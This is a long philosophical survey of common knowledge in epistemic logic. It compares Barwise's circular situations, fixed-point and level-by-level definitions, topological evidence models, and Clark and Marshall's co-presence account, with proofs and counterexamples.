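A definition is viciously circular if one has to understand the term already in order to apply it. Barwise's definition is not, even though "common knowledge" appears on both sides of its one-sentence version. The model replaces that sentence with an equation, the Solution Lemma guarantees that exactly one set solves it, and a general definition of "supports" determines whether a given situation supports that set. None of these steps uses the notion of common knowledge. It is just as legitimate to define 2 as the number x for which x = x/2 + 1.

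If ordinary set theory is consistent, allowing sets to contain themselves does not lead to a contradiction like the one that follows from Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Dropping the Foundation Axiom cannot introduce a contradiction, since removing an axiom only reduces what one can prove, and adding Aczel's axiom in its place does not introduce one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these sets describes how to reduce them to ordinary sets, so one could treat statements about circular sets as abbreviations for statements about ordinary ones.

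Lismont shows how to remove the circle from the theory of common knowledge in particular. He turns each situation into a possible world, where an agent knows a proposition when some situation the agent knows there makes it true. A situation supports s_c exactly when the usual formula for common knowledge is true at the corresponding world. The worlds need not be circular sets, since they can be labeled with ordinal numbers. But Lismont then has to define common knowledge by levels again, including levels beyond the finite ones. Whether the shared situation is coherent is a separate question from whether it requires more than all the finite levels.

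Clark and Marshall raise a more practical objection. They study how a speaker can use a phrase such as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" and be sure that the listener will think of the right film. On Harman's definition, the speaker has to check that they both know which film it is and that they both know q. But q is the proposition that they both know which film it is and both know q, so she has to check this in turn. Clark and Marshall conclude that the definition is shorter than the hierarchy, but that checking whether it is satisfied need not be easier.

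This does not apply to the theorist, who needs only a finite check to confirm that the face-up cards are common knowledge in the poker hand h, even though the unrolling is endless. The theorist lists a few pairs of a situation and an infon: h with each infon in s_c, and t, t_a and t_b with each of their own members. The theorist then verifies that other pairs on the list provide whatever the clauses require of each pair.

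Alma's position is different, because she cannot inspect the infon (K, b, t_b) to see what Boris knows. If she tries to work out what he knows step by step, starting from the cards, she faces the series that Clark and Marshall describe. She doesn't need the series if she can tell at once that she and Boris are looking at the cards together, and Clark and Marshall think that this is what usually happens. People look for evidence that they, their listener and the thing in question were openly present together, and infer the common knowledge directly from it. The evidence then has the same role as the basis in Lewis's account, and the evidence itself need not be circular.

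The hardest version of the charge is that t and the knowledge of t each depend on the other. In the ordinary sense of "know", Alma can know t only if t is the case. But t is the case only if Alma and Boris know it. So it seems neither could be the first to know t, since there would be nothing yet to know.

Two playing cards leaning against each other are similar. Each stays up because the other does, so neither could have stood there first. The arrangement is still possible, but one cannot build it a card at a time without holding a card up. Likewise, Alma and Boris can come to know t together when the dealer turns the ace over in front of them. The argument shows only that they cannot come to know t one after the other, which Barwise's definition does not require them to do.

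The comparison also shows where the model is incomplete. A full explanation of why the cards are standing includes how they were placed as well as how they support each other. Barwise's equation describes only the resulting situation, and it would be the same whether the players had seen the ace, heard the dealer announce it or read about it in a message they opened together. To explain how Alma and Boris got into t, the model needs something like Lewis's state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe, or the shared environment that Barwise treats as a separate view.

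## Does the self-referring situation say more than every level of mutual knowledge?

Barwise's shared situation supports every finite level of mutual knowledge, as unrolling its reference to itself shows. Whether all those levels together imply the shared situation is disputed. Barwise compared definitions by levels, by fixed points and by shared environments, and held that no two of them are equivalent, "contrary to accepted wisdom". However, there is a correct proof that the definitions by levels and by fixed points are equivalent. Lismont and Mongin attribute the disagreement to the choice of models. The two definitions are equivalent in ordinary possible-worlds models, but not in a wider class of models that makes weaker assumptions about what an individual knows.

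### The textbook proof

Let M₁ = K_N(p) be level 1, M₂ = K_N(M₁) be level 2, and so on. Let the hierarchy, M_ω, be the intersection of all these levels. Let G be the greatest solution of the fixed-point equation X = K_N(p ∩ X). The claim is that G = M_ω.

G lies inside every level of mutual knowledge of p, as any public event that entails p does. Because K_N is monotonic, G = K_N(p ∩ G) lies inside both K_N(p) and K_N(G), and we need only these two inclusions for the earlier argument about public events.

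For the other half, it is enough to show that M_ω also solves the equation, because G contains every solution. By K1, M_ω lies inside p, so p ∩ M_ω is simply M_ω, and we need K_N(M_ω) = M_ω:

K_N(M_ω) = K_N(M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ ∩ …)
= K_N(M₁) ∩ K_N(M₂) ∩ K_N(M₃) ∩ … (by K3)
= M₂ ∩ M₃ ∩ M₄ ∩ …
= M_ω.

The last line holds because M₂ lies inside M₁, so leaving M₁ out changes nothing. The argument depends on the second line, because monotonicity alone does not guarantee that someone who knows each level also knows the whole hierarchy.

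The proof needs only part of K3, because each level entails the one before it. I will call this part the **limit condition**: someone who knows every proposition in an infinite sequence, where each entails the one before it, also knows their conjunction.

Van Benthem and Sarenac, in *The Geometry of Knowledge*, explain the equivalence by this same step. They consider relational models, in which an agent at each state leaves certain states open and knows whatever is true in all of them. Aumann's partitions are a special case. If every state that Ann leaves open is in M₁, in M₂, and so on, then every such state is in M_ω. So K3 follows from the way these models define knowledge, without a separate assumption. Lismont and Mongin accordingly find Aumann's framework too poor to suggest any interesting difference between the two kinds of definition.

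### A counterexample with an ace

In Barwise's model, a player knows a body of facts only if she knows a single situation that supports all of them, so the limit condition can fail.

Take Alma's ace of spades again, with f for the infon that she has it, and build a ladder of situations:

d₀ = {f}
d₁ = d₀ ∪ {(K, a, d₀), (K, b, d₀)}
d₂ = d₁ ∪ {(K, a, d₁), (K, b, d₁)}

and so on. Each situation adds to the previous one that both players know the previous one.

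In d₀ nobody knows anything. In d₁ both players know only d₀, which contains the ace, so level 1 holds. Level 2 fails in d₁ because it requires each player to know a situation in which level 1 holds, and level 1 does not hold in d₀. In general, d_n supports levels 1 to n but not level n+1, because the highest situation that anyone knows in it is d_{n−1}.

Let s be the union of all the situations d_n. It contains f and, for every n, the infons (K, a, d_n) and (K, b, d_n). Every finite level of mutual knowledge holds in s. Level n+1 holds because each player knows d_n, which supports all the levels up to n.

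Yet s does not support the shared situation t = {f, (K, a, t), (K, b, t)}. For that, Alma would have to know a situation that supports everything in t, and she knows only the situations on the ladder. If one of them supported (K, a, t), then some lower one would have to support everything in t, including (K, a, t). The same would be true of that lower one, and so on down to d₀, which contains no knowledge infons. So no situation on the ladder supports t.

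Nobody in s is mistaken, since every infon in every d_n is also in s. Alma can combine any finite number of the facts she knows, but not the whole infinite collection. If she knows one fact through d₃ and another through d₇, for example, then d₇ supports both. The failure therefore differs from the earlier case, in which she knew about each of her two aces separately but not about the pair.

The ladder works like the hall with the caretaker. If we treat d₀, d₁, d₂, … and s as states, level 1 removes d₀, level 2 removes d₁, and after all the finite levels only s is left. The next stage removes s too, because in s nobody knows a situation in which the whole hierarchy holds.

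Letting both players combine everything they know does not repair this. The union of the situations they know is s itself, so we add (K, a, s) and (K, b, s) to s. Each player now knows that every finite level holds, but the shared situation still fails, because the next stage requires each to know a situation in which both know the whole hierarchy, and s is not such a situation. Alma and Boris have each combined their knowledge, but neither knows that the other has. Repeating the step moves the failure up one stage each time.

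The players must therefore satisfy the limit condition in the actual situation, in the situations they know about, in the situations known in those, and so on. The textbook proof does not need a separate assumption for this, because K3 already applies to every state of the model.

### Every ordinal, and a condition under which finite levels are enough

Lismont proves that a situation supports the shared situation exactly when it supports the shared situation's approximations at every ordinal stage, finite or infinite. The result adapts a theorem by Barwise.

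The proof in one direction extends the unrolling of t past the finite levels. The other direction requires finding a single situation that supports every stage. Suppose that the approximations hold at every ordinal, but that each situation Alma knows fails to support some stage. The situations she knows form a set, so some ordinal is greater than all the stages at which they first fail. The approximation at that ordinal requires her to know a situation that supports every earlier stage, but none of them does. This is a contradiction, so at least one situation she knows supports every stage. The same argument applies to Boris, and then again inside the situations that each of them knows, so the whole circular condition holds.

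By the same argument, the finite levels are enough if each player knows only finitely many situations, and the same is true in every situation they know about, and so on. If each of Alma's situations failed at some finite level, there would be a highest such level, and the levels above it would fail for her. So if all the finite levels hold, one of her situations supports them all. The ladder is an exception only because Alma knows infinitely many situations, which fail at higher and higher levels.

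Lismont connects Barwise's model to possible worlds through neighbourhood models. For each state, these list the propositions that the agent knows there, rather than the states the agent considers possible. Monotonicity requires that whenever a proposition is on the list, everything it entails is on the list too, but the list need not include the conjunction of propositions that are on it.

Lismont turns a collection of situations into such a model by taking the situations themselves as states. A proposition is on Alma's list at a situation when it is true in at least one of the situations she knows there. Her list at s therefore contains every finite level, since each is true somewhere on the ladder. It does not contain the whole hierarchy as a single proposition, because that is not true in any d_n.

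Lismont then proves that a situation supports the shared situation exactly when common knowledge holds at the corresponding state of the neighbourhood model. He matches the stages of the two constructions one by one and applies the result about ordinals. A neighbourhood list may contain two members but not their conjunction, so "everyone knows p, and everyone knows that everyone knows p" can be weaker than "everyone knows that p is true and that everyone knows it". Lismont uses the stronger version at each stage, as does the fixed-point equation.

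### An interval that shrinks past the finite stages

If we defined common knowledge by the finite levels of mutual knowledge alone, then in a neighbourhood model something could be common knowledge without everyone knowing that it was. Lismont and Mongin think a definition should exclude this. Mutual knowledge starts a regress, because everyone may know p without everyone knowing that everyone knows it. Common knowledge is supposed to end the regress, so when p is common knowledge, everyone should know that it is.

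Lismont gives an example in which the process of adding levels of mutual knowledge continues past all the finite ones. The states are the real numbers from −2 to 2, and all the agents know the same things. They know a proposition at every state from a lower point to an upper point, inclusive. The lower point is halfway from the proposition's lowest point to the next integer above it, and the upper point is halfway from its highest point to the next integer below it. The next integer is always a different number, so a highest point of 1.5 gives an upper point of 1.25, and a highest point of 1 gives an upper point of 0.5.

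Let p be the trivial proposition that some state or other obtains, which is the whole interval. The stages are then as follows.

| Stage | States where it holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3/2 to 3/2 |
| 2 | −5/4 to 5/4 |
| 3 | −9/8 to 9/8 |
| ω (all finite levels) | −1 to 1 |
| ω+1 | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| ω+2 | −1/4 to 1/4 |
| ω+ω | only 0 |
| ω+ω+1 | none |

At each finite stage, the interval's endpoints move closer to −1 and 1 without reaching them. The overlap of all these intervals is the interval from −1 to 1, which everyone knows only at states from −1/2 to 1/2. At state 1, then, every finite level holds, but the agents do not know that they all hold. The limit condition fails there because everyone knows each of the shrinking intervals but not the interval they shrink to. This happens because when an endpoint reaches 1, its next integer becomes 0.

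Lismont's proof stops there, since he needs only state 1. If we continue with his rule, the endpoints close in on 0, and after a second infinite run of stages only state 0 is left. The next integer above 0 is 1 and the next one below is −1, so the lower endpoint moves up to 1/2 and the upper endpoint moves down to −1/2. No state is both at least 1/2 and at most −1/2, so the set is empty from this stage on.

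So the greatest fixed point is the empty set. Nothing is common knowledge in this model, although every finite level of mutual knowledge of p holds in half of it.

The model is artificial in other ways. At state 2, nobody even knows that some state obtains, which violates K2. The rule depends only on a proposition's endpoints, so at state 0 everyone "knows" the proposition {−2, 2}, which is false there. The example proves that the stages can continue well past the finite ones, but it gives no reason to think anyone's knowledge works this way.

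### Why no stage is late enough for every model

Heifetz (1999), in *Iterative and fixed point common belief*, studies two logical systems that allow infinitely long sentences. In the stronger system, beliefs combine as they do in relational models, and common belief is provably equivalent to the conjunction of all the finite levels of mutual belief. In the weaker system, beliefs satisfy only monotonicity, and common belief implies every level of mutual belief, including the transfinite ones, "but is never implied by it".

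This seems to contradict what we have just seen. In any one model the stages must stop shrinking at some ordinal, and what remains is the greatest fixed point. Heifetz himself had proved a similar result in *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* (1996), showing that in monotonic neighbourhood models the definition by levels is equivalent to a fixed-point definition if the levels continue through the transfinite ordinals.

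The two results are compatible because the ordinal at which the stages stop depends on the model. Every model has such an ordinal, but no single ordinal works for all models. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no single whole number is larger than all of them.

We can continue the ladder past s by letting d_α, for any ordinal α, contain f together with both players' knowledge of every lower situation. Then s is d_ω, and the first attempt to repair it is d_{ω+1}. Each d_α supports stage α but not stage α+1. For any stage, then, there is a situation where that stage holds and common knowledge fails, so no valid proof can lead from that stage to common knowledge.

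No sentence can conjoin the stages at every ordinal either, because even an infinitely long sentence has only a set of parts, and there are too many ordinals to form a set. The fixed-point definition captures in one short equation what no sentence about levels can express in the monotonic system. Heifetz calls it more powerful in this sense.

Even when beliefs do combine, a logic with only finite sentences and proofs cannot derive common belief from all the levels. Heifetz (1996) shows that in systems at least as strong as the relational one, some sets of sentences are consistent but have no model. One such set contains "level n holds" for every n, together with "it is not common belief that p". A finite proof can use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite selection could be true, so no finite proof refutes the set. In a relational model, however, the sentences cannot all be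 true together.

### Evidence that arrives in pieces

The counterexamples so far use models in which knowledge behaves oddly or comes in separate packets. Van Benthem and Sarenac obtain the same separation with much better-behaved knowledge. In their models, each agent has a stock of possible pieces of evidence, each a set of states. An agent knows p at a state when some piece of evidence that is true there entails p. The set of states where two pieces are both true is also a piece. Mathematicians call such a stock a topology and its members open sets.

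Knowledge of this kind satisfies K1, K2 and K4, and anyone who knows two things knows their conjunction. But someone can know infinitely many things without knowing their conjunction. In van Benthem and Sarenac's example, an agent's evidence about the position of a point on a line consists of short open intervals. If the point is at 0, she can know that it lies within 1/10 of 0, within 1/100, and within any other positive distance. She cannot know that it is exactly at 0, because every open interval around 0 contains other points. The same is true of measurement if we can make our instruments as accurate as we please but never perfect.

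We can apply the idea to the concert messages from Aumann's model. Suppose B writes to say the concert is off, and the two phones then confirm each other's messages forever, unless a message goes missing and the exchange stops. Each person's only evidence is which messages they have received. Neither has a clock, so they can't learn anything from silence. If exactly n messages arrive, level n of mutual knowledge holds and level n+1 fails, as before.

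In the state where every message arrives, each level of mutual knowledge holds, because enough messages eventually arrive to establish it. But A would need evidence that no message ever goes missing to know that the whole hierarchy holds, and whatever she has received so far is compatible with the next message going missing. This is the only state in which the whole hierarchy holds, and nobody in it knows that it does. The only solution of the fixed-point equation is therefore the empty set, so it is never common knowledge that the concert is off.

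In a partition model, the answer would be the opposite, because A would have the complete, endless record of messages. The state where they all arrive would therefore be in a cell of its own.

Van Benthem and Sarenac's own proof uses the plane of points with rational coordinates. One agent's evidence consists of horizontal stretches and the other's of vertical ones. Van Benthem and Sarenac place an infinite row of shrinking squares along the horizontal axis, approaching the origin from the right. In the nth square, they choose where p is true so that level n holds everywhere on the axis but level n+1 fails somewhere on it. This is possible because no finite level implies the next in their logic, and they can copy any finite counterexample onto the plane. Outside the squares, p is true everywhere.

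Every finite level holds at the origin. For level n+1, the horizontal agent can use a stretch so short that it meets only squares numbered n or higher, and the vertical line through the origin meets no squares. But every horizontal stretch around the origin meets some square, and in each square some level fails. So the horizontal agent does not know at the origin that all the levels hold.

Van Benthem and Sarenac admit that the plane may have no deeper meaning as a picture of information, and that they would like a more natural set of points. They also find that the usual axioms for fixed-point common knowledge are complete for the rational plane, just as they are for relational models. So a logician who works only with those axioms cannot tell the two kinds of model apart. The axioms describe the fixed point, and the paper leaves open which axioms describe the hierarchy in these models.

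Their topological models also give a simple test for the fixed point. It is common knowledge that p exactly when both agents share a true piece of evidence that entails p. Such evidence is a public event. There is no public event in the endless exchange, because A's evidence and B's always differ by a message.

### Inductive reasons and a single basis

Namachivayam's common inductive knowledge, which allows people to change their minds a limited number of times, has the same structure. Namachivayam proves that having some true reason to believe a proposition behaves like knowledge in a topological model. If one has a true reason to believe a proposition, then the proposition is true, and one also has a true reason to believe that one has such a reason. True reasons for two propositions combine into a true reason for both, and the same follows for any finite number. One reaches the fixed point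 by continuing the levels of mutual knowledge through the transfinite.

The endless exchange shows that the finite levels are not enough here either. A can now go beyond her evidence. After three messages she might guess that no more will come, and take it back if one does. But she still cannot have a reason to believe that all the messages will arrive. Suppose her method is to answer yes to this after some number of messages. If the exchange stops there, nothing further arrives to change her mind, and she stays wrong. To be reliable, she must therefore answer no after every message, even if all of them do arrive. In that case there is a true reason to believe each finite level but no such reason to believe the whole hierarchy.

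The result is different if all the levels rest on one state of affairs, a basis W, and we consider only what people have reason to believe because of W. Namachivayam proves that having reason to believe something because of W does distribute over infinite conjunctions. This is because if W and a person's evidence together entail each proposition on an endless list, they entail the whole list. The finite levels derived from W are then enough, and everyone has W as a reason to believe that they all hold.

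A basis of Lewis's kind closes the gap, but Namachivayam finds a drawback in requiring one. In an example with three states, no state of affairs generates common inductive knowledge of a certain proposition if Alice and Bob each tolerate one change of mind. If Alice tolerates two, a basis exists in every state where the proposition is true. The fixed-point definition always gives the same answer however many changes of mind people tolerate, as long as everyone tolerates at least one.

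### How plausible the limit condition is

The limit condition neither implies nor follows from the more familiar idea that people can combine any two things they know or believe. In the ladder, Alma can combine any two things she knows but fails the limit condition. Belief measured by probability can meet the limit condition without allowing such combinations. Suppose Carla counts as believing whatever she thinks is at least 90 per cent likely. She may believe each of two things without believing their conjunction, which can be less than 90 per cent likely. But if she believes every proposition in a shrinking sequence, she also believes their conjunction, because its probability is the limit of theirs. The finite levels are therefore enough for this kind of belief, provided that each is defined as "everyone believes that p is true and that the previous level holds".

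Whether the condition is plausible for knowledge depends on what "know" means. If knowing something means that it is true in every state one's information leaves open, the condition is true by definition. Barwise holds a similar view. He thinks the assumptions that make the levels equivalent to the fixed point are false for common knowledge, but "not so implausible" for simply having information, at least in finite situations. This restriction fits the argument about Alma's stock of situations, because if she and everyone she knows about have only finitely many, there cannot be a different one for each level.

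I see no general reason to accept the condition for knowledge that rests on particular evidence. The endless exchange violates it, although nobody in that example reasons badly. But such a case requires infinitely many pieces of evidence, which no actual person has. When Alma and Boris see the ace turned over, that one event supports every level, and it equally supports the claim that all the levels hold. So among real people, it is very unlikely that every finite level holds while the shared situation fails.

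The difference still matters for choosing a definition. In the endless exchange, every level of mutual knowledge is eventually established, but at any moment only finitely many have been. Neither person could ever treat the cancellation as openly known between them. The cancellation is still common knowledge under the hierarchical definition, but not under the fixed-point definition.

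## Is being in a shared environment the same as having common knowledge?

When the dealer turns over the ace, Alma and Boris are sitting at the same table looking at the same card, and each can see that they both are. They do not have to reason through successive levels of knowledge. Several theorists define common knowledge in terms of this kind of shared environment. Lederman associates the approach most closely with Barwise, and lists related definitions by Lewis, Harman, Heal, Milgrom, and Clark and Marshall.

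Lederman introduces it with the idea of "the scene". In Heal's restaurant, the colour of the tablecloth, the position of the bar and whether music is playing are all part of the scene that both diners take in. The ornaments on the ceiling may not be. It is also part of the scene that both diners are normal perceivers who are paying attention, and so that each of them knows the scene. Lederman then takes "part of the scene" to mean "entailed by the scene". On this view, people have public information that p when there is some E, a shared environment, such that:

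1. E holds;
2. E entails p;
3. E entails that everyone knows that E holds.

Let E be the restaurant scene and p the proposition that a quarrel has broken out. E entails both p and that both diners know E. So E entails that both diners know something that entails p. Since both know E, both also know something that entails that both know something that entails p, and so on without end. Lederman's proof uses four principles about entailment and does not assume that the diners draw any conclusions. If they are ideal reasoners, who know whatever follows from what they know, we can replace "know something that entails" with "know" throughout, which gives the whole hierarchy.

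For ordinary people, being in a shared environment can differ from having common knowledge even at level 1. Suppose two beginners are looking at a chess position from which White can force mate in five moves, and neither has noticed this. Let E be the fact that this position is openly in front of them both. E entails that White can force mate, and it entails that both players know E. By the three clauses, the forced mate is therefore public information between the players, though neither knows about it. One could restrict the scene to what is obvious in it, as Lederman's examples suggest, but then entailment no longer determines what is public. Lewis's account has less trouble here, because the players can have reason to believe that White can force mate without believing it.

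### Co-presence instead of an endless list

Clark and Marshall reached their version of the shared environment by asking how Ann can ask Ben about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" and be sure he will think of the right film. The early edition of the newspaper announced *A Day at the Races*, and the late edition corrected this to *Monkey Business*. If Ann knows that Ben has seen the correction, but he doesn't know that she has, he may still think of the wrong film. As with the professor's whispers, one can keep extending the story so that one more condition holds and the next fails. Ann would seemingly have to check infinitely many conditions before speaking, yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds.

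Ann could limit herself to checking the first few conditions, because the later ones rarely fail when these hold. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally do this. In one experiment they cite, at most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle one person thinking about what another thinks about them, yet children of six to eight often use phrases like "the dog" correctly. Their main objection is that the best evidence for one condition is equally good evidence for all the others. The best evidence that Ben knows that Ann knows which film is showing would be that the two of them had read the correction together, and this would support every other condition just as well, so Ann doesn't need to check even a short list.

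They call this kind of evidence triple co-presence: the speaker, the listener and the thing in question are openly present together. In an example they adapt from Schiffer, two people sit across a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and at the other. Let them be Ann and Ben again. Ann makes three assumptions:

- **Simultaneity:** she and Ben are looking at the candle and at each other at the same time.
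- **Attention:** Ben is taking in what he is looking at.
- **Rationality:** Ben would draw the same conclusions in her place as she does.

Ann concludes that Ben knows there is a candle. By the rationality assumption, Ben concludes the same about her. Since she can work this out, she knows that he knows that she knows, and the reasoning can continue indefinitely. Clark and Marshall put this into Lewis's form, with co-presence and the three assumptions as the basis. Ann needs to be confident only of the basis. She can then store "we mutually know that there is a candle" as a single item in memory and derive a particular level if she needs it.

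She has to assume more when the evidence is weaker. If the candle is in view but Ben has not looked at it yet, she must assume that he can find it. If they looked at it earlier, she must assume that he remembers. When she says "I bought a candle yesterday", the candle is linguistically co-present, and she must also assume that Ben has understood her. If she then mentions "the wick", she relies on both of them knowing that candles have wicks.

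Clark and Marshall allow one further basis, community membership. Two educated Americans can take it for granted that George Washington was the first president. But this basis already requires mutual knowledge, because Ann and Ben must mutually know that they both belong to the community. Clark and Marshall acknowledge the problem and suggest that people establish this mutual knowledge through co-presence. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes personal from communal common ground. It links personal common ground mainly to memories of particular events and communal common ground to general knowledge.

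The word "openly" is essential to the definition of co-presence. In one of the newspaper stories, as with the shop windows that Ruth and Tess walked past, one of the higher levels fails. Ann sees in a mirror that Ben is watching her notice the correction, but Ben does not realise that she sees him. Sharing a room with the newspaper is therefore not enough. Ann and Ben must share a situation that cannot hold without both of them knowing that it holds, as Lederman's third clause requires.

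According to *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, the father's announcement gives the muddy children common knowledge if it is common knowledge that they all understand it simultaneously. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops a variant of common knowledge that can arise at different times for different people, with a separate event for each person. Ordinary common knowledge arises for everyone at once, in the same event. The variant is still a greatest fixed point, so the circular form of the definition does not depend on simultaneity.

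### The link between environment and fixed point

In state notation, E is a shared environment for p at w when w ∈ E, E ⊆ p and E ⊆ K_N(E). Let C be the greatest fixed point, the largest set for which C = K_N(p ∩ C). The proof below uses only monotonicity.

**Every shared environment for p is a subset of C.** Since E ⊆ p, p ∩ E equals E, so the third clause becomes E ⊆ K_N(p ∩ E). A set X is self-supporting if X ⊆ K_N(p ∩ X), and U is the union of all self-supporting sets.

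Each self-supporting X lies inside U, so monotonicity gives K_N(p ∩ X) ⊆ K_N(p ∩ U), and hence X ⊆ K_N(p ∩ U). This holds for every such X, so U ⊆ K_N(p ∩ U). Let V = K_N(p ∩ U). Since U ⊆ V, monotonicity gives V ⊆ K_N(p ∩ V), so V is self-supporting and therefore lies inside U. Hence U = K_N(p ∩ U), which makes U a fixed point. Every fixed point is self-supporting, so U contains all the others and is C. Since E is one of the sets that make up U, E ⊆ C.

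The states in which p and C both hold form a shared environment. The set p ∩ C entails p. It is also a subset of C, which equals K_N(p ∩ C). So whenever p ∩ C holds, everyone knows that it does.

A shared environment for p therefore exists at a state exactly when p is true there and is common knowledge in the fixed-point sense. The proof does not use the limit condition, so this equivalence holds even where all the finite levels together are not enough for the fixed point, as in the endless exchange of messages.

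K1 says that whatever is known is true, so when C is common knowledge, it entails p, and p ∩ C is the same as C. When C is common belief, it can hold even if p is false. For example, after a mistaken station announcement, Carla and Dan may commonly believe that the 6.15 will not run. Since this belief is false, nothing that holds can entail it. We can cover their case by weakening the second clause to require only that E entail that everyone believes p. For beliefs that rest on a given basis, Namachivayam proves the corresponding result that if a proposition guarantees that everyone believes both it and p, then it lies inside the greatest fixed point for common belief.

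### The same pattern in the other accounts

The accounts of Aumann, Lewis and Barwise all follow this pattern, but they differ in what it takes to "know" the environment and in how p has to follow from it.

| Account | The environment | How people stand to it | How p follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | A public event | It is true in every state they cannot rule out | p is true in every state of the event |
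| Lewis | A basis, such as a station announcement | They have reason to believe that it holds | The basis indicates p, perhaps only inductively |
| Clark and Marshall | Open co-presence, with assumptions about the people | They have reason to believe that it holds | As in Lewis |
| Harman and Barwise | A situation that includes everyone's knowledge of it | Each knows a situation that supports everything in it | The situation supports the basic facts |

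Another version replaces knowledge with a high enough probability. Lederman notes that the standard definition of common belief to a given degree follows the shared environment rather than the hierarchy.

Bozdag and Roy note that Lewis's account has a more "externalist" flavour than the hierarchy, because it refers to shared aspects of people's informational surroundings instead of their states of mind. Lederman's definition allows something much less external, since his E can be any state of affairs that meets the clauses. The proof above took E to be the proposition that p is true and commonly known. Allowing such an E makes the equivalence easy to prove, but this E doesn't explain how the common knowledge arose. To explain why a quarrel is in the open, one has to describe the environment in other terms, such as who is sitting where and what they can see and hear.

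### Barwise's division of labour

Barwise preferred the fixed point as an analysis, but he thought the shared environment has its own role in explaining how people use common knowledge. The proof counts any set of states as an environment, and under that definition the environment and the fixed point are equivalent wherever p is true. This seems to contradict Barwise's claim that no two of the three views are equivalent. But if an environment has to be a concrete part of what is going on, the two can differ even in his own card model.

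In the poker hand h, the face-up cards are common knowledge, but no part of the hand is a shared environment. Alma knows t_a, which is the shared situation t with her hidden ace added, and Boris knows t_b, which is t with his hidden king added. If some part e of h were a shared environment, it would have to include Alma's knowing t_a and Boris's knowing t_b, because h contains no other items about what they know. Since Alma would know e, t_a would have to support Boris's knowing t_b, including his king. But in t_a Boris knows only t, which does not contain the king.

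This happens whenever people know more than they share, which is nearly always. The fixed point leaves out what they don't share, and it is the same whether the common knowledge came from a face-up card, an announcement or a message. A definition of common knowledge should cover all three cases, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed point.

But people's behaviour can depend on which of these environments they are in. Clark and Marshall give linguistic evidence of this. With the candle between them, Ann can say "That candle is beautiful." She cannot say "That price is high" unless there is a price tag to point to, although "The price was $3" is good English. Pointing words like "that" go with physical co-presence. Pronouns and phrases with "the" often refer back to something already mentioned, and proper names go with what a whole community knows. If speakers relied only on the resulting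 common knowledge, it would be hard to explain why their choice of words so closely follows the source of that knowledge. Clark and Marshall treat this match as indirect evidence that speakers use co-presence, and it fits the role Barwise gives the environment.

Barwise also distinguishes knowing something from merely having the information. A shared environment guarantees only that people have the information. The beginners at the chessboard both have the information that White can force mate, and each has the information that the other has it. But neither knows that there is a forced mate, so White will not play for it.

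### Two candidates from topology

Van Benthem and Sarenac look for Barwise's third view in their models of evidence, and find the idea of a shared situation "somewhat more mysterious" than the other two. In these models, a set of states E is open for agent i if, whenever the actual state is in E, the agent has true evidence that it is. In terms of knowledge operators, this means E ⊆ K_i(E). The sets that are open for both agents are exactly the public events, and they form the intersection topology.

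We can treat this collection as the evidence of a collective agent, who knows p when some true set in the collection entails p. By the equivalence proved above, this agent knows p exactly when p is common knowledge in the fixed-point sense. So shared pieces of evidence do not distinguish Barwise's second and third views.

The true product topology gives a stronger notion. Suppose two agents want to know where a point lies on a map. The first knows exactly how far north it is, but can measure how far east it is only to within a margin, which she can make as small as she likes but never zero. The second knows exactly how far east it is, but can measure how far north it is only to within such a margin. A set is open in the product topology if every point in it has a small rectangle around it that also lies inside the set. The corresponding collective agent knows p only if p would remain true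 when both coordinates were slightly off at once.

The two agents can have common knowledge of a proposition that the product agent does not know. For example, let p be the proposition that the point is either at the origin or off the diagonal, the line of points that are as far north as they are east. If the point is at the origin, the first agent knows that its northward distance is zero. The origin is the only point on the diagonal with that distance, so she knows p. The second agent knows p by the same reasoning about east. If the point is off the diagonal, each agent can establish this with a small enough margin. So both agents know p whenever it is true, and p is common knowledge at the origin. But every rectangle around the origin contains other points of the diagonal, where p is false, so the product agent does not know p at the origin.

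Any set that is open in the product topology is also open for both agents, so whatever the product agent knows is common knowledge. The example shows that the converse fails. Van Benthem and Sarenac say that this stronger notion "might be said to model" Barwise's third view, but they have reservations because the product topology needs states that are pairs of coordinates, and so has no general definition for other models. Its logic is also weak, since it adds only one principle to the usual ones for each of the three agents, which is that the two individual agents know whatever the product agent knows.

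Van Benthem and Sarenac also notice a resemblance to branching quantifiers, a device in logic for making several choices independently. When the first agent knows that the second knows p, the second agent's margin can depend on where the point lies within the first agent's margin. For the product agent, the two margins must be chosen independently. They find the analogy tantalising but do not know what it means for knowledge.

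Another of their results is stronger evidence against the identification. No formula built from what the two agents know can define what the product agent knows, even if it uses fixed points, but the shared environment is defined by what each person knows, including what each knows about the environment itself. The product agent's knowledge is a further condition on how the states are laid out, and an ordinary scene, such as a candle on a table, has no coordinates to which that condition could apply.

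## Can people with limited reasoning and inexact perception have common knowledge?

A definition of common knowledge can be coherent and still not apply to anyone. People have finite minds and inexact perception, and two people hardly ever notice something at exactly the same time. Critics have based an objection on each of these facts, and the objections apply to different accounts.

### Finite minds

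Heal (1978) and Clark and Marshall (1981) doubted that people could have common knowledge as the hierarchy defines it, because the hierarchy has infinitely many levels. Clark later wrote that common belief in this sense "requires an infinitely large mental capacity". The objection applies to the hierarchy as a description of what people actually know or believe. Lewis avoids it because his levels are reasons to believe, and Gilbert avoids it by assigning the levels to people's smooth-reasoner counterparts. Harman and Barwise replace the hierarchy with one circular condition, which still implies every level.

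Lederman thinks the objection is weak even against the hierarchy. For every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times. He therefore has infinitely many beliefs without any effort. Any theory of belief has to allow for such cases, so the number of levels cannot be the problem.

The Santa Claus beliefs, however, all follow from a simple one, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. Lederman asks what the corresponding basic belief would be for the levels of common belief, and suggests that a modified version of the shared environment might supply it. Until someone works this out, his reply shows only that a finite mind can hold infinitely many beliefs, and leaves open whether it can hold all the levels of common belief.

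The philosopher Robert Stalnaker goes further and argues that believing all the levels is easier than believing only some. On his account, a person believes whatever is true in all the possibilities she leaves open. Someone who believes the first six levels but not the seventh must then leave open a possibility in which the first six hold but the seventh fails, which is very subtle to represent. Lederman is not convinced that leaving possibilities open takes any effort. He leaves open, for every number n, that exactly n creatures live on other planets, and this takes him no effort.

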